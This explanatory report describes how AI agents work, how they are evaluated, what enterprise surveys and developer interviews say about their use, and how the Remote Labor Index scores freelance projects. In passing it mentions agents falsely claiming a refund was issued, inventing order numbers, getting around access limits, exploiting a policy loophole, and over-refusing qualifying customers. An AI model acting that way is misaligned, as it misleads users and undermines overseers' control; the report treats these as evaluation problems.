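# The limits of current AI agents in real work, and how to scope and test their deployment

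## What an AI agent is and how its work is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reacting to the results. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Once developers connect it to tools, such as a customer database or a payment service, it can also edit files, cancel orders, send money and make other changes outside the conversation. Developers build agents for programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, the four areas that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers in its large comparison of agents.

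*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, traces the basic design of AI agents to three publications from 2023. *Toolformer* showed that a model could learn when to call a calculator or a search engine. *ReAct* had the model repeat a cycle of writing out its reasoning, taking an action and observing the result, and most agents still use this cycle. *Reflexion* had an agent that failed a task write a critique of its attempt and keep it for the next one.

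### The agent loop

Take an online shop that lets an agent handle returns. A customer has bought a tablet for $989.70, wants to send it back and asks for the money on a Mastercard. The case comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks in which a second language model plays the customer and a written shop policy tells the agent what it may do. A run, meaning one attempt at a task together with the record of every step, goes roughly like this:

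1. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, sends the model its goal: the shop's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model produces an output. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before anything else. If the message contains an email address, the right output is a tool call: the name of a lookup function, with the address as its argument.
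3. The scaffold runs the lookup. The model never touches the database itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result, here a customer number, to the record.
4. The model receives the record again, now longer, and calls for the order details. The item, the price and the payment method come back.
5. The policy demands that the agent list the details of any change and get an explicit yes first. This time, then, the output is a message to the customer, and the loop waits.
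6. After the yes, the model calls the return function with the order number, the item and the account that should receive the money. The scaffold executes the call, and the order record changes.
7. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold ends the run.

A run can also end early. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the usual exit conditions, and under the *τ²-Bench* policy the agent transfers the customer to a person when its tools cannot handle the request. But some errors don't need to stop the loop. In the earlier version of the shop, *τ-bench* (2024), the exchange function returns short texts such as "Error: order not found". The model reads them like any other result and can then ask the customer for the number again or try a different order.

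Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ)  oₜ = E(aₜ)  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, which starts with the task description. The rule π, in practice the language model, turns that history into an action aₜ. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and f appends the action and the observation to the history. Each later action depends on this history. If a wrong order number enters it at step two, the number is still there at step six, and nothing marks it as wrong unless a later observation contradicts it.

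The scaffold is easy to overlook in published results, but it determines which tools the model has, how much of the history it receives and when the loop stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the model and the scaffold working together. A score reported for a model applies to that model with one particular scaffold. The same model may do better or worse with another, or cost several times as much to run.

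### Chatbots, fixed workflows, agents and teams of agents

Many products use a language model but are not agents. A chatbot answers in text and leaves the customer to act. For example, it explains the returns policy and links to the form. OpenAI's definition of an agent excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify messages, because the model in them does not control how the work proceeds.

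A fixed workflow comes closer to being an agent, but programmers write its sequence of steps in advance and call the model at set points. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which are directed by predefined code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A refund workflow might use a model to recognise that a message concerns a refund, then use ordinary code to check the delivery date, find the original payment method and issue the refund, then call the model again to word the reply. The model can misread the message, but it can't send the money to a different card because the code always refunds the original payment method.

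Published guidance differs on whether refunds suit a workflow or an agent. Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing, a workflow pattern in which a model sorts incoming messages into separate processes. OpenAI names refund approval as a good candidate for an agent because it involves exceptions and judgement, but adds that a deterministic solution may be enough for jobs without that kind of difficulty. A workflow is probably enough for a shop whose refund rules fit on one page. An agent is worth its extra cost when nobody can predict the steps. For example, a customer might have three orders, one of them still in transit, not remember which one contained the faulty item, and be willing to accept an exchange if the right colour is in stock.

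A single agent runs one loop and keeps the whole history in one place. Kim and colleagues still count it as a single agent when the model criticises and revises its own work. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or results. Kim and colleagues distinguish four structures. Independent agents work separately, and a program merges their outputs. Centralised systems route everything through one coordinating agent. Decentralised systems let the agents exchange messages directly. Hybrid systems combine a coordinator with direct exchange. In the shop, a manager agent could talk to the customer and call a refund specialist as if it were a tool. Dividing the task has an inherent drawback, because each agent has only the information that reaches it. If the manager's request omits how the customer paid, the specialist must look that up again or work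 without it.

### Helping a person and acting alone

Any of these systems can work with or without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or check an action before it takes effect. A refund agent, for example, can prepare a refund for an employee to review and issue, or it can issue the refund itself. If the draft is only half right, the employee can still make use of it by correcting it or asking for another. If the agent acts alone, the refund goes out before anyone can correct it.

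Results for employees working with an agent do not carry over to an agent working alone, or vice versa. A study of employees who use an agent measures their combined performance, which depends on how well the employees catch mistakes. Most benchmarks measure the agent alone, with a single attempt and no feedback. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of code changes by the research organisation METR, warns that human developers usually revise their work after comments from a reviewer, and the agents in the comparison had no chance to.

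The difference matters because an agent's mistake can itself be an action. When a chatbot misstates the returns policy, someone has to act on the false sentence before it does any harm. Albayaydh and colleagues report that researchers have begun to treat agents' mistaken actions as a separate class of error, "functional hallucinations", in which a call looks plausible and has the right structure but does the wrong thing. For example, when a customer leaves out the order number, the model might invent one instead of asking for it.

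*LedgerAgent* (2026) traces an error in the tablet case step by step. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent nevertheless offered to refund $989.70 to the Mastercard, and the customer said yes. The confirmation step did not catch the error because the customer was confirming their own request. A separate check between the model and the database compared the proposed change with the order data, blocked it, and returned the reason so the model could correct the call. A refund tool that accepted any card on file would have issued the refund immediately.

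An agent's mistakes also carry over into later steps. One wrong lookup can lead to a wrong return label, a wrong stock count and a confirmation email about the wrong order, even if the agent handles each later step correctly given the one before. As a rough estimate, if each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going right, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the run, about 60% of runs succeed. Real agents recover from some mistakes because a tool returns an error or the customer objects, so this estimate is too low when mistakes are visible and more accurate when they go unnoticed. The harm an unnoticed mistake can do depends largely on the permissions the shop has granted.

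### Success rate, cost and time

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of runs, or of tasks, that meet a stated standard. Most of the difficulty is in setting that standard. An agent's closing message is poor evidence, because the model can write that it has issued a refund when it has not. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards, and a sound test of a refund agent checks the payment record. Anthropic's sketch of such a test combines several graders, the components that score a run. One piece of code checks that the database shows the refund as processed and the support ticket as resolved. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the explanation was clear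 and followed the policy.

Even with a good standard, an average doesn't show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose an agent attempts ten kinds of refund ten times each and succeeds in 80 of the 100 runs. It may always succeed on eight kinds and always fail on the other two, in which case the shop can route those two to its staff. Or it may fail two times in ten on every kind, and then routing particular kinds to staff won't solve the problem. Researchers distinguish these cases with two further measures, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed).

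Cost per task depends heavily on the loop. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Because the scaffold sends the growing history back to the model at each step, one run can consume hundreds of thousands of tokens. Prices also vary widely between models. In September 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A run that reads 300,000 tokens would have cost $4.50 with the first and $0.03 with the second, before any charge for output. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that no rival beats on both. Cost per successful task is more useful to a business. If a run costs $0.50 and half the runs succeed, each success costs $1, plus whatever the business spends on finding and repairing the failures.

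The time per task should also include the time people spend correcting the agent's work. The minutes between request and result are easy to log, but if an agent finishes in four minutes and an employee then spends half an hour on corrections, the task took 34 minutes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) accounts for this by estimating how long a person would need to make each piece of an agent's code usable. METR's better-known "time horizon" is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how fast the agent works.

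### Why benchmark scores and results in use differ

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Fixing the tasks and scoring also removes much of what makes work hard. METR describes benchmarks as "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not".

Anthropic advises test designers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to state in the task everything that the grader checks. This is sound advice, because otherwise an agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. But real customers leave out details, such as when someone with two open orders writes that the thing doesn't fit and they want their money back, without saying which order they mean. *AM-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of missing information by taking 48 tasks with full instructions and adding six versions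 of each that leave something out.

Test environments are also tidier than workplaces. Test designers start each run from a clean state and supply the files the task needs. To compare the two settings, Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records. Employees in some of its positions could open 775 files. When two industry experts picked materials for individual tasks, as benchmark builders usually do, they chose about nine. Giving an agent only those nine files does much of the searching for it. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a database with no duplicate accounts or outdated policy pages. The model may also change after the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a product without notice, while keeping the product's name.

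A grader written in code can check whether a program runs, but it cannot easily check whether the documentation is good or whether the next programmer will understand the program. Kapoor and colleagues add that evaluations rarely detect or penalise actions that would be catastrophic in a live product. Graders can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that reject sound solutions because the tests were written to check one particular code change. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a *τ²-Bench* flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the customer, though the airline might well have considered it a failure.

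Developers can also fit an agent to the cases they have seen. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, therefore gives agents some example cases and scores their results on hidden ones. A shop that adjusts its refund agent until it passes fifty saved conversations likewise needs to test the agent on other conversations that it kept aside.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they would be in real use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reads the transcripts of its tests partly because software bugs can stop an agent from solving a task, so that the pass rate understates its ability. Live systems may also have protections that a test leaves out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running computer systems and has them act without confirmation. It cautions against treating its violation rates as a forecast for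 companies where people approve such actions and know the context. Whether a benchmark overstates or understates an agent's performance in a particular job, and by how much, has to be measured in that job.

### Ability, consistency and consequences

Evidence about agents answers three separate questions. Can the agent do the task? Does it do it every time? What happens when it fails?

Whether an agent can do a task, how often it succeeds, and what happens when it fails are separate questions, but people often quote an answer to one as if it settled the others. A single successful run shows that the agent can process a refund, but it is little evidence of how the agent will handle the next thousand customers. A high success rate over many runs is closer to what a shop needs to know, but it doesn't show what happens in the failures. If two refund agents each get 98 cases in 100 right, one might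 fail by handing two simple cases to a person unnecessarily, while the other sends refunds to two strangers. The shop should not treat these agents as equally good just because their success rates are the same.

The questions also need different kinds of study. Benchmarks with one run per task mostly measure ability. To measure consistency, researchers have to repeat the same task, reword it and introduce faults in the tools. Consequences are the hardest to study in a laboratory because they depend on what the agent can access and who notices its mistakes. Much of the evidence about them comes from live trials and incidents, which show how a failure spreads but seldom how often one occurs.

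## What companies and developers report about agents in use

Most published figures about agents at work come from surveys of managers about their own companies. Consulting firms, analysts and software vendors run these surveys, and each asks a somewhat different question, so the results are rarely comparable. Less evidence comes from the engineers who build the agents. They know less about profits but can say how many steps an agent may take, who checks its work and what breaks.

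### How many companies use agents

For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Respondents reported how far their organisations had gone with AI agents in each of eleven business functions, such as IT or marketing. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

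A company counts toward the 40% if it has rolled out an agent in a single function, such as IT, and no single function got above 12% across all respondents. Respondents also decide for themselves whether a product meets the definition. The research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents were genuine, and complained of "agent washing", the relabelling of chatbots and older automation software. A manager whose company bought a relabelled chatbot may well report that it uses agents.

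According to *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in "meaningful production" beyond simple chatbots. Forrester's summary doesn't give the sample size, the wording of the question, or a figure for the small minority, so the claim is better read as the judgement of analysts who talk to many companies than as a measurement.

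Y2 Analytics surveyed 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025 for Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026*. All were directly involved in agent projects at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, so the results exclude companies without such projects. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that around half of the surveyed projects were still proofs of concept. APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* reports from the same survey that 50% of organisations had agents in production for limited uses, 44% had them in broad use across selected departments, and 23% had them throughout the company.

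The two accounts are compatible because the APMdigest figures are for organisations and the ITPro headline is about projects. A company with one working agent and one prototype counts as a user of agents in the first, while half its projects count as "stuck" in the second. "Stuck" is also an interpretation, since a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish a stalled prototype from one that started last month.

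Other surveys widen the range of reported results. The consulting firm Deloitte found in 2025 that 38% of organisations were piloting agents and far fewer used them in production. IDM's *Unstructured Data Blocks AI Outcomes* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 purchasing decision-makers conducted for the file-storage company Nasuni, and ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) covers 740 senior leaders at large enterprises. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), published in November, reports the results of a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Germany that the firm 3GEM carried out in July and August.

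| Source | Time of survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2025 | Organisations actively using agents in production | 11% |
| APMdigest, on Dynatrace | Nov–Dec 2025 | Organisations with agents in production for limited uses | 50% |
| IDM, on Nasuni | March 2026 | Organisations with agents deployed at scale | 18% |
| ChapsVision | 2026 report | Leaders reporting agents in live production | 51% |
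| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | Organisations scaling agents in at least one function | 40% large, 22% smaller |
| SnapLogic | July–Aug 2026 | Enterprises deploying agents at scale or "fully prepared" to | 85% |

SnapLogic's 85% includes both companies that have agents at scale and companies that only believe they are ready, so it does not measure use. The other figures differ in date, in the companies sampled and in how much use a company needs to be counted. McKinsey's two figures are more informative than any comparison across the rows because they use the same measure in two successive years. They support the claim that large companies expanded their use of agents between 2025 and 2026, and that smaller ones on the whole did not.

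### Profits, costs and abandoned projects

Wider use of AI has not yet led more managers to report profits from it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same share as in 2025. This figure covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, so it is not a success rate for agents. The other 63% may still have benefited from AI. Eight in ten respondents said it had made them more productive personally, but time saved by individuals raises EBIT only if the company cuts costs or sells more as a result.

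About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey treats redesign as a lesson for other companies, but the group has only 92 members, and it is unclear whether redesign led to the gains or followed them. A company whose first AI projects succeed has more money and more reason to redesign its work.

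Costs are a more common complaint. In the McKinsey survey, one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said the same of agents. SnapLogic reports that 89% of enterprises had overspent on agents to some degree, and that only 42% could accurately forecast their future spending on AI. These findings are compatible because a company can overspend on agents without limiting its use of them.

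SnapLogic's best-known figure is that 54% of these enterprises have abandoned "agentic AI projects". The headline uses that phrase, but the text below it refers to "AI projects", a much larger category. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, covered the survey for the news site TechRadar under a headline that gave the reason as "unclear goals", though SnapLogic's finding concerned unclear business value. The figure also counts companies rather than projects. If 100 companies ran ten projects each and 54 of them dropped one, 54% of the companies would have abandoned a project, but only 5.4% of the projects would be gone.

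Surveys that count projects disagree on how many succeed. According to IDM, 57% of AI projects in the Nasuni survey were not delivering on their stated objectives. Two months later, Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reported that 78% of AI projects delivered real business value. The wording explains some of the gap, because a project can miss its objectives and still deliver value. Jitterbit also drew its 1,501 respondents from companies that had already begun using AI. Neither figure separates agents from other AI projects.

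In a survey published in October, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said vendors' products fell short of the promised business performance. In the same survey, 89% of leaders piloting or introducing agents expected significant benefits from them. Such expectations deserve little weight. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

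### Sponsors and what they sell

Many of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they report. Dynatrace sells observability software, which records what running systems do. Its respondents named security, privacy or compliance (52%) and the difficulty of managing agents at scale (51%) as the main barriers, and its chief technology strategist concluded that observability was vital. SnapLogic's technology chief said that enterprises need to connect AI to the right data and applications, and SnapLogic sells software for making such connections. In its survey, Nasuni blames badly managed files. Jitterbit, which describes itself as a leader in "accountable AI", found that buyers care most about AI accountability.

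The same pattern appears in a 2026 survey of 1,000 technology and data leaders by the data-platform company Teradata. Boston 25 News' *Companies keep spending on AI despite roadblocks on returns* (2026) reports that only 37% of organisations saw measurable business impact, which Teradata attributes to poor data foundations. But more than half of the leaders surveyed named the accuracy and reliability of agents' outputs as a significant barrier, and better data would remove only some of those errors.

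McKinsey and Forrester have a commercial interest in what they report. McKinsey advises companies on transforming their operations, and its report concludes that the companies that transform are likely to win. Forrester's article ends by inviting readers to read the full report and book a session. These interests don't make the findings false, and a company may sell a remedy because its customers have the problem. But the sponsor chooses which causes to ask about and which answer to put in the headline, so the counts in these surveys are more useful than the explanations.

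Analysts also disagree about whether the models or the companies using them are the main obstacle. Gartner's Anushree Verma said in June 2025 that the models were not mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. A year later, Forrester said the technology had arrived but companies were not ready for it. In ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it* (2026), Forrester analyst Brian Hopkins blamed weak orchestration, control and trust. Models improved between the two statements, so both analysts may have been right at the time. However, Forrester's examples are an internal software workflow at OpenAI, coding agents at Cursor and research agents at Anthropic. These companies build AI products, so their results are weak evidence of how agents would perform at a returns desk.

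### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Two figures recur in articles about failing agents. The first is Gartner's forecast, in a June 2025 press release, that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls.

Gartner did not publish a calculation behind the 40%, so the figure is an expert forecast, and nobody can know until the end of 2027 whether it was right. The release also contains a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, which readers can easily mistake for the basis of the forecast. The poll asked about investment, and nobody in it reported a cancellation. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the remaining 31% were waiting or unsure.

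Later accounts changed both the forecast and the reasons for it. Deloitte, citing the same press release, states that Gartner expects over 40% of projects to fail by 2027 because legacy systems, meaning a company's older software, cannot support them. The release mentions legacy systems only to warn that connecting agents to them is technically complex and can require costly changes. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed "over 40%" to "most" and "canceled" to "fail". In *Why most agentic AI projects fail*, Tombs, an executive at the data company Qlik, quotes the forecast accurately, then names poor data maturity as the most common reason that projects stall.

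These changes matter because each reason calls for a different response. If projects end because nobody can say what they are worth, a shop should work out the value of faster refunds before it builds anything. If they end because of old software, the shop should replace its order system first, which costs far more. A cancelled project also has not necessarily failed. Gartner described most projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept. A company that tries five ideas and stops two has cancelled 40% of its projects, but stopping some is a normal part of experimenting.

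### The "95%" figure

The second figure comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jitterbit (2026) repeats it in its usual form, that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots are failing. Generative AI includes every tool that drafts text or pictures, so the figure is not a failure rate for agents specifically.

Most of what is known about the researchers' sampling comes from secondhand accounts. State of AI's *AI Failure Pattern Library*, an unsigned web page, lists 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and 300 publicly known deployments. If these counts are right, the evidence combines data on interviews, employees and deployments, none of which is a random sample of pilots. It is unclear whether the 95% figure refers to companies, pilots or announced deployments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026)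 describes the report as a study of economic viability from the viewpoint of business executives, and the paper's reference list labels the report's findings preliminary.

Neither Jitterbit nor State of AI gives the criterion for failure, and the 95% figure means little without it. Suppose a shop tries a refund agent for three months, and the staff keep using it but the quarterly accounts don't change. The pilot succeeded if the test was continued use, but failed if the test was a measurable change in profit. Most new office software would probably fail the profit test in its first few months. The 95% may reflect how slowly returns appear, but a company can't use it to estimate whether its own agent will work.

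### What developers build

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers from 20 teams, 14 with a system in full production and six in the final pilot phase. They also surveyed engineers online, received 306 responses, and based their main results on the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers behind each figure varies. The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

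The main users were employees for 52% of the deployed systems, outside customers for 40%, and other software for the rest. Four in five practitioners had built their agent to raise productivity, and 66% allowed it minutes or longer to respond, because the person it helps would take even longer to do the task. For example, one interviewed team's agent prepares the paperwork that clinicians need to get an insurer's approval for treatment.

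Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agents take at most about ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fix the order of the main tasks in advance. For example, the insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each task, but it can't skip one or add another. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated checks test the result.

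Many of these systems would fall between agents and workflows as Anthropic defines them. Pan and colleagues accepted any system that respondents called an agent, agentic or an assistant. Their study therefore provides good evidence that tightly constrained systems can reach production, but much less evidence about agents that plan their own work from start to finish.

Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) use off-the-shelf models and steer them with written instructions instead of training them further. Seventeen use closed models from commercial providers. Most chose a model by trying the strongest ones available to them on the task itself, and they considered the running cost negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saves. The running cost is larger relative to the salaries saved at a refund desk, where staff earn less and each case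 takes only a few minutes.

People also do most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human evaluation and 52% used a language model as a judge, with many using both. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the outputs. Typically, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and an expert reviews the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

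Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. One reason is that regulated industries publish little data, and collecting and labelling it can take months. Another is that an agent that works with each client's own tools would need a separate test for every client. Some mistakes also surface late, for example when an AI agent's error in insurance work shows up as a financial loss or a delayed approval. Programmers can check an agent's work sooner, because they can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

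### Why teams give up capability for control

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle in development. When they asked practitioners to rank five groups of challenges, 11 of 29 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, against 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. That group includes scalability and speed as well as reliability, so the ranking alone doesn't establish that reliability is the main obstacle. The interviews are stronger evidence, because teams repeatedly described tests that covered too few cases and errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex.

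The interviewed engineers said that for now they put quality and correctness ahead of security, whereas Dynatrace's senior leaders put security and compliance first. The difference may come from their roles, since engineers see agents fail in daily work and executives are accountable for the risk. The engineers also said that they got much of their security from the same restrictions that make the agents reliable.

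Those restrictions make sense for a team that cannot test every case, because they limit the harm from mistakes even when the team doesn't know how often its agent will make them. Short runs leave fewer chances for error. If each step has a 95% chance of going right, as in the earlier estimate, about 77% of five-step runs succeed, compared with 60% of ten-step runs. A person who checks the result after five steps can also catch an error before the agent builds on it.

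Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage its mistakes can do. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One such agent investigates faults in live computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. If the diagnosis is wrong, the result is a bad report rather than a second outage. Three teams run their agents in a sandbox. Another team built a layer of simplified commands over the company's tools so that the agent never uses the tools directly. Another gives the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but has found that the agent can get around those limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

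Restricting an agent makes it less useful. If an agent can only propose a refund, an employee still has to spend time issuing it, which reduces what the agent saves. An agent that follows a fixed order of tasks will also struggle with the unpredictable cases that made an agent attractive. The interviewed teams accepted these losses because they were often replacing work that took people hours, so even a restricted agent left them better off.

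It's less clear that the restrictions cause the success. Agents in the full set of survey responses, which includes prototypes and research systems, ran for more steps than the deployed ones. Pan and colleagues read this as a sign that teams tighten the limits as they approach release, but the same difference would appear if the looser systems were never released. In five of the 20 cases, connecting the agent to existing systems and their security and compliance rules also restricted its functions or the scope of its deployment. Deloitte was wrong to attribute the legacy-system explanation to Gartner, but the difficulty is real.

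### When a new model breaks a working agent

Switching to a better model does not always improve an agent. Developers told Pan and colleagues in interviews that their scaffolds, instructions and tests become fitted to one model's behavior, and that a newer model can break a workflow that used to run. One team that builds assistants for software development therefore has to keep older models running alongside new ones.

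This could happen to a refund agent. Suppose the first model offers refunds too readily, so the shop adds several stern warnings to the agent's instructions. A newer model that follows instructions more strictly might then refuse customers who qualify. It might also write the refund reason as a full sentence instead of a single word, and the code that reads the reason might fail as a result. Both problems could occur even if the new model scored higher on every public benchmark.

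Model upgrades also help explain why so few teams train models further. Training takes examples, effort and money, and a team has to repeat much of it when the underlying model changes. Written instructions are quicker to adapt, which makes them the safer choice even where training would give better results at first. However, instructions can also become hard to manage. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents had instructions of under 500 tokens, while about 12% had more than 10,000. Interviewed developers said long instructions tend to build up as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies.

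Pan and colleagues found in interviews that an upgrade can break an agent, but they don't say how many teams this happened to. Some providers swap models without notice, so a shop that buys its refund agent from a vendor could see the agent's behavior change overnight even though the shop changed nothing.

### How far the developers' answers carry

The study's percentages are rough estimates. Only 111 of the 306 survey respondents gave the stage of their system. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 56% to 80%. For the 74% who rely on human evaluation, based on 31 answers, it would run from about 59% to 90%. Neither sample was random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, through events and an online course linked to the University of California,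 Berkeley, and through social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas.

The selection also favours agents that worked well enough to deploy. Teams whose agents never got past the prototype appear only in the unfiltered data, and companies that gave up on agents had little reason to answer the survey. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often projects succeed. Its data are also self-reported. Developers said their agents were ten times faster than people, but only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Technology companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM and at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

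The answers are also a year or more old. The interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and stronger models have become available since. In Dynatrace's later survey, at the end of 2025, respondents said that people still verified about seven in ten agent decisions, and 87% of their organisations were building or deploying agents that need human supervision. The McKinsey survey shows that more large companies were scaling agents by the middle of 2026. The ten-step limit may have risen since the interviews, most plausibly in programming, where automated tests give quick feedback, but neither survey covered how many steps an agent may take before someone looks at its work.

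## Whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an agent can finish a whole piece of paid work without help, which managers' and developers' reports of how they use agents don't show. It tests agents on jobs that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, runs the index with the American data company Scale AI. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, the best agent reached 41.3%.

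### How the index works

The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, audio, game development and data analysis. Freelancers spent more than 6,000 hours on them and valued the work at $143,991. The median price is $200 and the median working time is 11.5 hours, but a few very large projects raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours.

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded projects that had incomplete files, required talking to the client, or produced results the judges couldn't open in a web browser. A few dozen projects came from outside Upwork's categories or from work that its creators had put online.

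Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the finished work the professional delivered. The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats the judges can open. Its instructions include the sentence "Do not ask any questions", so it has to interpret anything unclear in the brief by itself.

Human judges then compare the agent's work with the professional's. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work, 2 if the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and 3 if it is also better overall. Three judges assess each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3.

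The automation rate gives no partial credit, so a film with excellent pictures but no sound counts the same as an empty folder. To detect progress among the failures, Mazeika and colleagues also have judges compare two agents' work on the same project. They convert the results into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. They set the professionals' score at 1,000, and the best agent in October 2025 scored 509.

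The professionals get a perfect score because the researchers kept only projects in which the human work satisfied the brief. Some freelancers deliver work that clients reject, so an automation rate of 41% doesn't mean that a newly hired freelancer would have succeeded on the other 59%. The judges also excuse minor flaws and inessential omissions in the agent's version if the professional's version has similar ones.

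Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the first round. Agreement is easier when nearly everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to drop as agents' work improves. They checked every accepted deliverable a second time. They also rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no work that judges had wrongly rejected. Finding no errors in 50 projects is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than double the best agent's score at the time.

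### One project from brief to verdict

In one architecture project, a client wants a new bathroom and a better furniture arrangement in an apartment. The client supplies a scanned official floor plan in metric units, an enlarged plan of the bathroom, photographs and some extra measurements.

In the brief, the client asks for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a materials board and an editable 3D model. The client also wants six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, and plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the layout the designer considers best. The designer must also redraw the scanned floor plan to scale as a clean CAD file.

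These files have to fit together. If a wall is 20 centimetres out of place in the redrawn plan, every furniture layout based on that plan will be wrong. The images have to show the same room as the 3D model, and the toilet has to be where it is on the client's plan.

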